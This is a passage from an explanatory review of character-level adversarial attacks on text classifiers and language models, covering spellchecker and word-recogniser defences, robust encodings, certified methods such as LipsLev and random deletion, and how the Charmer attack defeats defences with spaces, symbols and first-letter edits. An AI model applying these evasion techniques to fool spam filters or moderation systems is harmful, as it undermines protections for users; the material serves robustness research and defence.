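The spellchecker reversed fewer than 10% of TextBugger's whole-word replacements, which probably account for some of the remaining successes. But both tests favoured the spellcheckers, because each attack chose its misspellings without a spellchecker running.

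### The semi-character network

Inner scrambles are difficult for spellcheckers that rely on edit distance, because a scrambled word can be many edits from the original. The network that Sakaguchi and colleagues built in 2016 avoids this problem by ignoring the order of the inner letters. It represents each word by three lists of letter counts:

$$x = [\,b,\ i,\ e\,].$$

The list $b$ records the first letter, $e$ records the last, and $i$ counts the letters in between. For "University", $b$ contains U, $e$ contains y, and $i$ contains two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v. "Uinervtisy" gives the same lists, so the network receives the same input for both spellings.

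These lists contain the same information as the key that identifies colliding words, so the network can distinguish "form" and "from" only by using the preceding words. It usually succeeds, but its errors include "from" for "form" and "three" for "there".

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the network with three spellcheckers on 50 sentences in which they had damaged every eligible word. The table shows the percentage of words each one restored.

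| Corrector | Inner scramble | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enchant (open source) | 57.59 | 35.37 | 89.63 |
| Commercial spellchecker A | 54.81 | 60.19 | 93.52 |
| Commercial spellchecker B | 54.26 | 71.67 | 73.52 |
| Semi-character network | 99.44 | 85.56 | 97.04 |

Enchant turned the opening of the "Cambridge" email into "Ecuadoran to a searcher at Brigade Nerviness". The network made only one mistake in the whole passage, writing "research" for "researcher".

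The comparison favours the network because it had trained on the same kinds of misspelling and was tested only on words in its 10,000-word vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues object that a network with a vocabulary of only a handful of words could score 100% under such rules. Rare words matter more in an attack because the attacker can choose to misspell them.

### Three ways to handle unknown words

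Pruthi and colleagues placed an improved semi-character network in front of several classifiers. Their version uses the words on both sides of each position. They trained it on film reviews in which they had changed each word with an insertion, deletion, swap or adjacent-key substitution. They limited its vocabulary to 10,000 words, and 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in the training reviews.

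When the network can't identify a word, it outputs the unknown-word token, UNK. The researchers tried three fallbacks for these cases:

- **Pass-through** gives the classifier the word as typed, including any misspelling.
- **Neutral word** replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- **Background model** uses a second recogniser, trained on a separate set of 54,000 film reviews with a vocabulary of more than 78,000 words.

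They compared these with After the Deadline, an open-source, context-aware spellchecker. They chose it because it performed much better than Hunspell, a common spellchecker that doesn't use context. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. The word errors come from a separate test, in which they randomly misspelled every word of four or more letters except stopwords.

| Correction before BERT | Wrong words per 100 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
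|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Network, pass-through | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Network, background model | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Network, neutral word | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The background model made the fewest word errors, but the neutral word protected BERT slightly better, by 2 points with one edit and half a point with two. The neutral word also did better than the background model with each of the three other classifiers, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

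All three fallbacks worked much better than retraining BERT on misspellings that had fooled it, which raised its accuracy under one-edit attacks to only 47.0%.

The network was especially effective against swaps. With the neutral word, BERT scored 88.3% with no attack, one swap or two swaps. Swapping inner letters doesn't change the network's input, so its output can't change. This protection depends on the boundary-letter rule, because moving a first or last letter changes the input. With pass-through, BERT's score fell to 85.5% under one swap because unknown words reached it with their letters still swapped.

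### Sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues explain the neutral word's advantage by the number of different outputs an attacker can produce. If a hundred misspellings all lead to the same wrong word, the attacker has only one wrong input to try on the classifier. If they lead to twenty different words, one of these is more likely to cause an error. The researchers call this property sensitivity and define it as

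$$S_{W,V}^{A} = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right].$$

Here $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ are the versions of sentence $s$ that edits of type $A$ can produce, $W$ is the recogniser, and $V$ converts its output into the classifier's input. The symbol $\#_u$ counts the distinct results, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over sentences. To measure this, the researchers altered one randomly chosen word in each sentence.

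Deleting one inner letter from "miserable" gives seven possible misspellings. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network restores the word in four cases and outputs UNK in the other three, and that the background model then restores one of those three and turns the others into two different wrong words.

| Fallback | Wrong words | Different inputs to BERT | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 3 | 4 ("miserable" and three misspellings) | 4/7 = 57% |
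| Background model | 2 | 3 ("miserable" and two wrong words) | 3/7 = 43% |
| Neutral word | 3 | 2 ("miserable" and "a") | 2/7 = 29% |

The background model is the most accurate in this example, but it gives the attacker more options than the neutral word does. Sensitivity measured for BERT's type of input across all four types of edit followed the same order, at 30.3% for pass-through, 14.7% for the background model and 11.3% for the neutral word.

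The results also depend on the type of classifier. With a word-level classifier, which maps most misspellings to UNK anyway, pass-through had lower sensitivity than the background model (11.3% vs. 13.1%) and was more robust, with higher accuracy under one edit (63.2% vs. 59.6%), although it made more word errors.

Sensitivity is less useful for comparing types of edit. It can't fall below $1/n$, so a word with only six possible swaps scores at least 17%. The neutral word's measured score on swaps was 17.5%, even though swaps did no damage.

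An ordinary spellchecker can make a classifier less accurate on misspelled text. The spellchecker After the Deadline lowered the word-level network's accuracy under one edit from 58.6% to 55.8%, and lowered the accuracy of the network that used both words and characters from 56.6% to 48.5%. This is probably because the spellchecker turned misspellings into many different real words, some of which changed the classifier's answer.

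Insertions are easy to correct but still useful to an attacker. The background model got fewer words wrong after random insertions (6.4 per 100) than after random deletions (8.1 per 100). But when an attacker chose the edit, BERT's accuracy was lower against insertions (76.5%) than against deletions (79.3%). This is partly because the attacker has many more insertions than deletions to try, as with undefended models.

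### What correction costs

On unaltered film reviews, the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy by 2 points, from 90.3% to 88.3%. On reviews attacked with one edit, it raised accuracy by 29.2 points. If accuracy is all that matters, the neutral word is worth using once attackers write more than about 6% of the texts.

The neutral word lowered accuracy more when BERT had to judge whether two news sentences meant the same thing. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the neutral word replaced some correctly spelled names. Replacing two different names with "a" removes a difference that may decide the answer. Pass-through left accuracy at 89.0% and did better under one edit, with 84.5% against 82.5%. With two edits, the neutral word was ahead by one point, which is only two sentence pairs in these tests of 200 examples.

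A spellchecker can also change the meaning of an instruction. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies attacks on robots that follow written commands, and gives the example "put the pan on the tray". If the spellchecker's word list contains "pen" but not "pan", the robot may receive a command to move a pen. The same spellchecker may leave "st@ove" uncorrected, because the symbol can split the word into pieces with no clear correction. A stricter defence replaces each command with the closest match on an approved list, but it can't handle commands outside the list and sometimes picks the wrong match.

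Gao and colleagues raise two further objections. Their spellchecker could not process texts in batches and was slow on large numbers of them. Correction also hides the evidence that someone misspelled a word on purpose. In their collection of spam and ordinary email, about 70% of unknown words were in spam, so a strange spelling was a useful clue that an email was spam. However, correction also reveals the word that a spammer was trying to hide, and they did not measure which effect is larger.

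*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports a related problem in a detector of AI-generated text. Some attacks replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as Cyrillic. Cleaning up these characters at detection time was an effective defence, but cleaning the training texts as well removed examples the detector could have learned from. The final version therefore trains on the original texts and cleans text only at detection time.

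### Newer correctors

Later neural correctors make more use of context. *NeuSpell* (2020) presents a toolkit of ten correctors, including one that combines the semi-character network with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector based on its context. In the same film-review test, this corrector protected classifiers better than Pruthi and colleagues' recognisers in most cases.

Other defences don't try to work out the intended spelling. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes one that hides parts of the text and has a language model fill them in from context. This improved accuracy against DeepWordBug and two attacks that replace words. Another, DiffuseDef, changes the vectors that a model computes from the text. It adds random noise to them, removes noise in repeated steps and combines several results.

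Correction has been much less reliable for language models that answer questions. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged 10% of the words in each prompt with a random adjacent-key substitution or swap. They tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024: a spellchecker, a "noise-aware" prompt, and self-repair, in which the model corrected the text itself. The model answered yes/no questions about a passage (from BoolQ) and school mathematics problems (from GSM8K). The table gives accuracy in percent, partly calculated from the paper's recovery rates.

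| Questions and typos | Clean | With typos | Spellchecker | Noise-aware prompt | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, keyboard | 83 | 73 | 76 | 58 | 13 |
| Yes/no, swap | 83 | 73 | 72 | 65 | 11 |
| Mathematics, keyboard | 81 | 65 | 67 | 61 | 73 |
| Mathematics, swap | 81 | 67 | 63 | 60 | 67 |

Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the spellchecker changed the result by at most four questions, too few to show whether it helped or hurt. Self-repair clearly hurt performance on yes/no questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model rewriting parts of the passage that it needed for the answer. However, 13% is far below what guessing would achieve, so many replies may not have contained a usable answer.

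A larger model with 70 billion parameters did better as a corrector, but not consistently. It fully repaired the damage from keyboard typos on the yes/no questions and made no difference in the other three conditions.

Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that replaced rare or fragmented words with nearby dictionary words. It restored the original word 67–70% of the time, with a false-repair rate of 22–25%. Across four models and two sets of questions, it never significantly improved accuracy, and in one case it significantly reduced it. The researchers argue that a wrong but fluent word does more harm than a broken one because nothing marks it as wrong. Accuracy returned to its original level when they supplied the correct words, so the corrector's wrong choices were the main obstacle.

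Some of the damage could not be repaired from the text alone. If a swap turns 48 into 84, both are valid numbers, and there is no way to tell from a dictionary which one the writer meant. Models gave wrong answers to 77% of the mathematics problems where a swap hit a number, compared with 33% of the others. However, changing a number can also change the correct answer, so some answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered problem. Restricting swaps to strings of at least four characters would have protected most of these numbers.

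## How can the rules give a guarantee against every permitted misspelling?

A defence that has withstood every known attack may still fail against the next one. A guarantee has to cover every text the rules allow, which can mean hundreds of millions of texts for a four-word review. Jones and colleagues made this possible with robust encodings, a method that replaces each word with one member of a group of easily confused words before the classifier reads it. Most of a word's permitted misspellings then give the classifier the same input.

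### Grouping words that share a misspelling

The rules allow one edit in every word, and the first and last letters must stay. The method then works as follows:

1. Take 100,000 common English words and list the permitted misspellings of each.
2. Link two words if they have a permitted misspelling in common.
3. Divide the linked words into groups.
4. Replace every word with the most frequent word in its group.
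5. If a string is not on the word list, find the most frequent word it could be a misspelling of, and use that word's replacement. If there is no such word, use a blank.
6. Train the classifier in the usual way, on texts with these replacements.

The system never has to work out which word the writer meant. It only has to treat the original and the misspelling alike.

The paper illustrates this with words including "at", "aunt", "abet" and "about". "At" shares the misspelling "aut" with "aunt" and "aet" with "abet". "Abet" and "about" share "abot". "At" and "about" have no misspelling in common, because one edit to "at" gives at most three letters, while one edit to "about" leaves at least four.

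The simplest version follows every link, so it puts all four words in one group and replaces each with "at". No misspelling of the four can then change the classifier's input, but the classifier can no longer distinguish "at" from "about".

The boundary-letter rule keeps such groups from growing much larger. Two words can share a misspelling only if they have the same first letter and the same last letter. If those letters could change, "at" would also be linked to "it", "an" and "as".

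### Balancing stability and fidelity

A good grouping has to meet two competing aims. Stability means that a word's misspellings lead to few different replacements. Fidelity means that different words remain distinguishable. For a grouping $C$ of words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, Jones and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2 .$$

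Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the word's relative frequency, and $|B_\pi(w_i)|$ is the number of different replacements that the word and its permitted misspellings can receive. The vector $v_i$ has a 1 in the position for word $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of these vectors over the word's group, weighted by frequency. Adding a rare word to a common word's group reduces fidelity only slightly, because the average stays close to the common word's vector. Joining two common words reduces it much more.

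Both scores are negative, and higher is better. The best possible stability is −1, when every word has a single replacement, and the best possible fidelity is 0, when every word has its own group. A weight $\gamma$ combines them:

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C).$$

The researchers chose $\gamma = 0.3$, which gave the highest robust accuracy on a development set of film reviews. Their procedure starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose union raises $\Phi$ most, and stops when no merge would raise $\Phi$.

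The table shows this for the four words, using invented frequencies of 70% for "at", 25% for "about", 4% for "aunt" and 1% for "abet".

| Grouping | Replacements for at, about, aunt, abet | Stability | Fidelity | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word alone | 1, 1, 2, 4 | −1.07 | 0 | −0.749 |
| "At", "aunt" and "abet" together, "about" alone | 1, 1, 1, 2 | −1.01 | −0.094 | −0.735 |
| All four together | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.00 | −0.446 | −0.834 |

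The procedure first merges "at" with "aunt", then adds "abet", and stops there because adding "about" would reduce fidelity far more than it would increase stability. Only the rare word "abet" can still lead to two replacements, since its misspelling "aet" becomes "at" and its misspelling "abot" becomes "about".

### Checking every case

The method encodes each word separately, so the possible inputs to the classifier are the combinations of each word's possible replacements. Suppose that in "the movie was miserable" three words have one possible replacement each and the fourth has two. The 432 million permitted texts then produce only two inputs, and running the classifier on both covers every permitted text. Finding the replacements also takes little computation, because under these rules "miserable" has only 390 forms to look up.

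With the balanced groups, 66% of film reviews had one possible encoding, as did 25% of the examples in RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text implies another. Most examples in both sets had fewer than nine. For the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 encodings, the researchers skipped the check and counted the attack as successful.

This gives the exact robust accuracy rather than an upper bound. The shortcut does not work for a word recogniser that uses context, because misspelling one word can change the recogniser's output for neighbouring words.

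The table shows average accuracy in percent on the six tasks that Jones and colleagues used for their attacks on BERT. The typo corrector is the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, which falls back on the neutral word.

| System | No attack | Under a limited attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | At most 6.6 |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | At most 12.2 |
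| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | At most 35.3 |
| Groups that follow every link | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Balanced groups | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The balanced groups were 2.1 points less accurate than the typo corrector on unattacked texts, but their robust accuracy was at least 36 points higher. They were 10.1 points less accurate than plain BERT on unattacked texts, which is a large loss if attacks are rare.

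The loss of accuracy without an attack also varied by task. It was only 3.9 points for judging whether two news sentences meant the same thing, but 15.5 points for MNLI, the larger of the two implication tasks. On RTE, the robust accuracy was 49.8%. RTE has two possible answers, so a program that always gave the same one would do about as well, and no misspelling could change its answer.

The groups that follow every link give each listed word a single replacement, but misspellings still lower the score by 2.7 points. Jones and colleagues attribute the drop to words outside the list. For instance, a rare name may start out as a blank, and one edit can turn it into a possible misspelling of a listed word.

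Attackers gained little from being allowed to edit every word, because editing four words was enough to bring accuracy down to the guaranteed level on each task. On film reviews, the balanced groups guaranteed 80.7% accuracy even with an edit in every word, while the word recogniser had scored 75.0% against a single edit.

### Inner scrambles

Inner scrambles are easier to defend against because they never change a word's key (its first letter, sorted inner letters and last letter). The method can therefore group words with the same key, such as "form" and "from", and no scramble can move a word to another group. The same is true of strings outside the word list.

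The classifier receives the same input before and after the attack, so its accuracy was 81.4% both without an attack and against every permitted scramble. This is only 4.8 points below plain BERT.

The guarantee against inner scrambles lowered accuracy less than half as much as the guarantee against single edits, even though long words have far more inner scrambles than one-edit misspellings. With this defence, the loss depends on how many words share misspellings, and few English words are inner scrambles of each other.

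Each guarantee covers only the misspellings allowed by the rules used to build the groups. The one-edit version covers "thae mvie wis misreable" but not "th movie as miserable", which drops the last letter of "the" and the first letter of "was". It also does not cover two edits in the same word.

### Limiting the number of edits instead

Some certified defences limit only the edit distance, wherever the edits fall. An attacker may change first letters, short words and spaces, up to a fixed number of edits in the whole text.

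Brute force is possible for a single edit, but slow. In their 2025 paper on certified robustness, Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted up to 33,742 altered versions of a film-review sentence and 85,686 of a news text. Trying all of them took two to four seconds per film-review sentence and at least 16 minutes per article in a fake-news collection. They did not try this for two edits.

Their own method, LipsLev, needs one run of the classifier. It relies on a bound $G$ on how much one edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the correct label leads by 2.6 and one edit can change the lead by at most 1, then two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6 and cannot change the answer. For a text $S$ with predicted label $y$, the guaranteed number of edits is

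$$k^\star(S) = \min_{\hat{y} \neq y} \left\lfloor \frac{f(S)_y - f(S)_{\hat{y}}}{G_{y,\hat{y}}} \right\rfloor .$$

To find $G$, the researchers bound how much an edit can change the letter vectors, how much each layer can magnify that change, and how much the final layer can turn it into a difference between two labels. They then multiply these bounds. Edit distance applies only to strings, so between layers they use the ERP distance, which extends it to sequences of vectors. During training they divide each layer's output by its bound, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below.

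The table gives accuracy in percent for the version with the best one-edit guarantee on each collection. The exact figures come from brute force, and the fake-news results use only 50 articles.

| Texts | No attack | One edit, exact | One edit, guaranteed | Two edits, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| Film-review sentences | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
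| Full film reviews | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-news articles | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

LipsLev took less than 0.02 seconds per text, but its bound is often loose. On news topics, the classifier withstood every one-character edit on 62.1% of texts, but LipsLev could confirm this for only 38.8%. It did much better on the fake-news articles. Longer texts were generally easier to certify, probably because one letter matters less in them.

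The training method also lowers accuracy. On a validation set of film-review sentences, the same kind of network scored 86–89% with ordinary training, which gave no guarantee, and 63–67% with LipsLev's.

These are small networks with a single convolutional layer, and adding layers made the results worse. The method is hard to extend to current language models because their tokenizers merge letters into larger units, and because a standard transformer (the design behind BERT and most newer models) has no finite bound on how much it can magnify a change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with such bounds, describes LipsLev as a first step in applying these networks to language.

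### Deleting words at random

A different approach works with any classifier, including transformers. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced it for sequences in general, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text classification with more than two labels. The system makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability $p$, classifies what is left of each copy, and returns the most common label.

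Suppose an attacker has replaced $r$ words. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change each label's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. If the top label has share $\mu_y$ and the runner-up $\mu_{y'}$, the answer is safe as long as the lead exceeds $2(1-p^r)$, which gives a guaranteed number of edits of

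$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu_{y'} - \mu_y}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula also covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of these with substitutions. With 90% of words deleted, a lead of 38 percentage points in the vote is enough to guarantee the prediction against two edits, and even a unanimous vote guarantees it against no more than six.

The edits here are to whole words, so any misspelling of one word counts as one substitution, however many letters change. Splitting a word with a space counts as two edits. A guarantee for two words therefore covers every misspelling of any two words, but not a text with ten misspelled words. Robust encodings allow an edit in every word but restrict what that edit may be.

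A guarantee against any change to a word can also be too strict. If a model must still call "the movie was miserable" negative after any one-word substitution, it must also call "the movie was wonderful" negative. Huang and colleagues saw the largest loss of accuracy on film reviews, and suggest this is because a single word such as "not" can determine the opinion a review expresses.

*AdaptDel* improves the method by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts, because these can lose more and still be recognisable. Its second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the deletion rate separately for texts of different lengths. The table compares them using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The first figure in each pair is the accuracy without an attack. The second is the average number of word edits guaranteed, counting wrongly classified texts as zero.

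| Texts | RoBERTa alone | CERT-ED, 90% deleted | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6% / 0.75 | 56.2% / 0.77 |
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3% / 2.35 | 88.1% / 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.8% / 5.03 | 96.9% / 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2% / 4.94 | 95.1% / 10.69 |

Spam filters and news classifiers can use evidence from anywhere in a long text, so they lose little accuracy when most of the words are missing. Yelp ratings are harder to predict this way, and accuracy drops by more than ten points for a guarantee that covers less than one misspelled word on average.

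Both methods estimate the vote shares by running the model 5,000 times per text, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. LipsLev's guarantees have no such uncertainty. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied random deletion to their own small networks, it guaranteed less than LipsLev on news topics (4.6% against 38.8% for one edit) but more on film-review sentences (22.4% against 14.6%). The comparison probably understates random deletion, because Huang and colleagues get better results by training the model on texts with words deleted.

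*CluCERT* (2025) extends certification to large language models. Its guarantee covers attacks that replace a limited number of words, but not attacks that add or delete words.

The newest work tries to reduce the computation required. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, run a computationally intensive certificate on a few hundred typical inputs and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new input, they then use one run on a randomly altered copy to decide whether to approve the answer. This replaces 1,950 runs in their main setup, although choosing the label still takes another 50.

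The test that needs less computation gives a weaker guarantee. On average, it wrongly approves at most 5% of inputs, but the risk can be higher for a particular text or category. It also approves fewer answers. On news topics, it confirmed correct answers for 66.3% of texts against one inserted token and 43.6% against two, compared with 84.7% and 75.2% for the full certificate. These text results cover only insertions, so they give no guarantee against an ordinary misspelling, which replaces a word.

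## What happens to these defences when one rule is dropped?

Word recognisers and robust encodings both fail on most film-review sentences once an attacker may change a word's first letter, change its last letter, or use characters other than lowercase letters. Dropping either of the other two Pruthi-Jones constraints has much less effect. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found this in 2024 by running Charmer, their character-level attack, against BERT with each defence in place.

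### All five rules or none

For the first defence, they trained Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and put it in front of an ordinary BERT. For the second, they trained BERT on texts encoded with Jones and colleagues' balanced groups. The attack could make up to ten edits in each of 872 film-review sentences. The table gives percentages.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success, all five rules | Attack success, no rules |
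|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43 | 96.65 | 100 |
| Word recogniser | 88.53 | 70.34 | 100 |
| Robust encodings | 83.94 | 0.96 | 100 |

With the encodings, BERT labeled 732 sentences correctly before the attack. Charmer fooled BERT on 7 of these when the attack had to obey the five rules, and on all 732 when it did not. The first result is expected, because the encodings' guarantee covers every text that the rules allow.

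The recogniser has no such guarantee. Its 70.34% means that BERT labeled only about 26% of all the sentences correctly, even though the attack obeyed every rule. Pruthi and colleagues had measured 68.0% accuracy against two edits in their own tests, but Charmer could edit more words, replace a letter with any other letter, and change longer stopwords such as "with". In one printed example, Charmer changed "astounding" to "antounding", which breaks none of the five rules, and the recogniser read it as "annoying".

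Without the rules, the recogniser may be worse than no defence. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits per sentence against it, compared with 1.47 against undefended BERT. Every successful attack takes at least one edit, so an average of 1.28 means a single edit was enough for at least 71% of the sentences. Against undefended BERT, one unrestricted edit succeeded on 64%. A likely reason is that the recogniser can turn a small change into a large one. For example, one misplaced space made it read "charming" as "cold running".

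### One rule at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then dropped each rule in turn and kept the other four. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Rule dropped | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None (all five apply) | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| Keep the first letter | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Keep the last letter | 93.91 | 71.72 |
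| Spare words under four characters | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Edit no word twice | 74.09 | 5.46 |

**Spaces and symbols.** Without the lowercase rule, the attacker can use any of the 55 characters that occur in the test sentences, including spaces and punctuation. Both defences treat whatever stands between two spaces as one word. A space inside a word therefore gives them two words to interpret, and usually neither piece is close to the original:

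| Original | After the attack | What BERT received | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | ch rming | cold running | Recogniser |
| desperate | des perate | does pleasure | Recogniser |
| affecting | aff ecting | adolf eating | Encodings |
| astounding | asto nding | also nothing | Encodings |

The encodings produce strange words even without an attack. In one example, "allows" becomes "angeles", although Charmer had not edited that word. This does little harm by itself, because the same replacement appeared throughout BERT's training data. An edit does harm when it changes which replacement BERT receives.

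Inserting a symbol can also remove a word. The encodings cover only misspellings made with lowercase letters, so a string such as "char$ming" matches no listed word and becomes a blank. An attacker can use this to delete the word that expresses the reviewer's opinion.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from spaces and how much from symbols, because one rule forbids both. The researchers report that both defences struggle especially with spaces, which are probably harder to guard against than symbols. A program could strip a dollar sign from the middle of a word before correcting the spelling, but to remove a stray space it has to work out which neighbouring strings belong together.

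**First and last letters.** The encodings put two words in the same group only if their first and last letters match. Deleting the first letter of "charming" gives "harming", which is therefore in a different group, and the guarantee doesn't cover such a change.

The recogniser also depends on a word's first and last letters because it reads them separately from the rest. Pruthi and colleagues trained it only on misspellings that left those letters unchanged, so it had no examples from which to learn that they might be wrong.

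Both defences did worse against changes to the first letter than to the last. The paper does not explain why, but a change at the end may do less damage because it often produces another form of the same word, such as "charms" for "charm", which leaves the opinion intact.

Allowing edits to short words made no difference to the encodings, because Jones and colleagues had built the groups to cover misspellings of words such as "the" and "was". With the recogniser, it let Charmer fool BERT on 33 more of the 772 sentences. Because the first and last letters must still stay the same, a three-letter word has only one letter to change and a two-letter word has none. Most short words also have little bearing on whether a review is positive, although "bad", "fun" and "not" are exceptions.

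Leaving short words unchanged can rule out far more texts than fixing the outer letters does, yet both defences depend far more on the outer-letter rule. The number of texts a rule excludes is therefore a poor guide to how much a defence needs it.

**Repeated edits.** The encodings' guarantee covers only one edit per word. Charmer nevertheless fooled BERT on only 40 of the 732 sentences (5.46%) when it could edit words repeatedly. This may reflect a weakness in Charmer's search. "Chaxming" is one edit from "charming" and should get the same replacement, so BERT's answer would not change. "Chxxming" is two edits away, matches nothing and becomes a blank. Charmer chooses edits one at a time by their effect on BERT's scores. The first of these two edits has no effect, so nothing leads the search to the second. An attack that tried pairs of edits within a word might succeed much more often.

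### Results on other tasks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated the test on two tasks about whether one text implies another (RTE and MNLI) and one about whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Each cell gives the attack success rate (%) against the recogniser, then against the encodings.

| Rule dropped | RTE | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all five apply) | 42.17 / 2.96 | 87.39 / 2.93 | 43.05 / 1.05 |
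| Use only lowercase English letters | 70.48 / 57.04 | 97.90 / 96.63 | 65.53 / 94.62 |
| Keep the first letter | 69.88 / 47.41 | 97.11 / 82.87 | 57.08 / 67.32 |
| Keep the last letter | 63.86 / 44.44 | 96.19 / 75.26 | 57.63 / 54.99 |
| Spare words under four characters | 45.78 / 2.96 | 92.51 / 2.93 | 46.19 / 0.79 |
| Edit no word twice | 42.17 / 6.67 | 89.36 / 9.81 | 42.51 / 3.81 |
| All five | 92.17 / 65.93 | 100 / 100 | 86.38 / 98.56 |

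The same three rules matter most on every task. The paper's claim that dropping one of them takes the success rate close to 100% holds for only some results, mainly on MNLI. On QNLI, the recogniser still stopped about a third of attacks when the lowercase rule was dropped, and more than 40% when either outer-letter rule was dropped. On MNLI, attacks against the recogniser already succeeded 87% of the time under all five rules, so dropping one could raise the rate by only 13 percentage points at most.

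The encodings' resistance on RTE means little, because BERT was right on only 48.74% of those examples before any attack, no better than guessing.

On QNLI, two success rates fell slightly when a rule was dropped. A perfect search would never do worse with more options, so Charmer must have missed some successful attacks. The best possible attack would succeed at least as often as the table shows.

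### Are the rules a fair test?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that the two defences give a false sense of robustness, because they work only against attackers who accept unrealistic limits. A spammer has no reason to leave a word's first letter unchanged just because a defence was designed for attackers who do.

This is a strong objection to relying on either defence in a spam filter or moderation system, but a weaker criticism of the encodings' guarantee, because Jones and colleagues claim protection only against misspellings that their rules allow. A success rate of 98.09% with spaces and symbols does not contradict a claim about inner letters, and the 0.96% rate supports it. The recogniser is harder to defend, because it failed on most film-review sentences under the rules its designers helped to inspire.

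Defenders of the rules can also argue that an attack matters only if people can still read the altered text, and that the rules allow the changes for which there is some evidence of readability. Reading experiments most clearly support the first-letter rule, on which both defences depend heavily. The experiments offer no comparable support for the ban on spaces and symbols, and dropping that ban did the most damage on film reviews. "Ch rming" breaks the ban and "chxrming" obeys all five rules, but the first is not obviously harder to read.

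The 2024 paper does not settle this, because it did not test its unrestricted examples on people and relied instead on edit distance and a similarity score from another model. Against the recogniser, altered sentences had an average similarity score of 0.90 without the rules and 0.85 with them, but this score can't show whether a reader would understand the text or notice the attack.

In a small human study, Pruthi and colleagues checked whether reviews kept their sentiment after attacks that followed their own rules. Of the attacked reviews, 48 of 50 did, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. Fifty reviews are too few to justify each rule separately, but there is no equivalent check for the attacks that succeeded 100% of the time.

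Most of the printed unrestricted examples look easy to read, and many change only one or two characters. But some successes may not be valid attacks. The unrestricted test allowed edits that create new words, and one example changes the name "nolan" to "no an". If an edit like this reverses the opinion in a review, a model that changes its answer is correct. In their later work on CLIP, Abad Rocamora and colleagues banned new English words for image search and image generation, so they do not object to every rule about meaning.

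The defences might be extended to a wider set of edits. A recogniser could train on split words and wrong first letters, but the 2024 experiments did not include one trained this way. Robust encodings would need much larger groups to cover changes to outer letters, and the classifier would then be unable to distinguish as many words. They would need a different design to cover changes to spaces, because the method encodes each word separately. Certified methods based on plain edit distance need none of the five rules, but their guarantees are limited.

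### Training on the attack itself

Abad Rocamora and colleagues favour adversarial training, in which the model learns from misspellings chosen to fool it. This needs no separate corrector, so there is no word-by-word step for a space to disrupt. They used a training objective called TRADES, which in its usual form is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(S,y)}\Big[\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(S),y\big) + \beta \max_{S'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(S)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(S')\big)\Big].$$

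The first term, the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$, is small when the model $f_\theta$ gives the original text $S$ its correct label $y$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far the model's label probabilities move when $S'$ replaces $S$. The weight $\beta$ balances accuracy against stability. During training, Charmer searches for the one-edit version $S'$ that moves the probabilities most, and the model then learns to reduce that movement.
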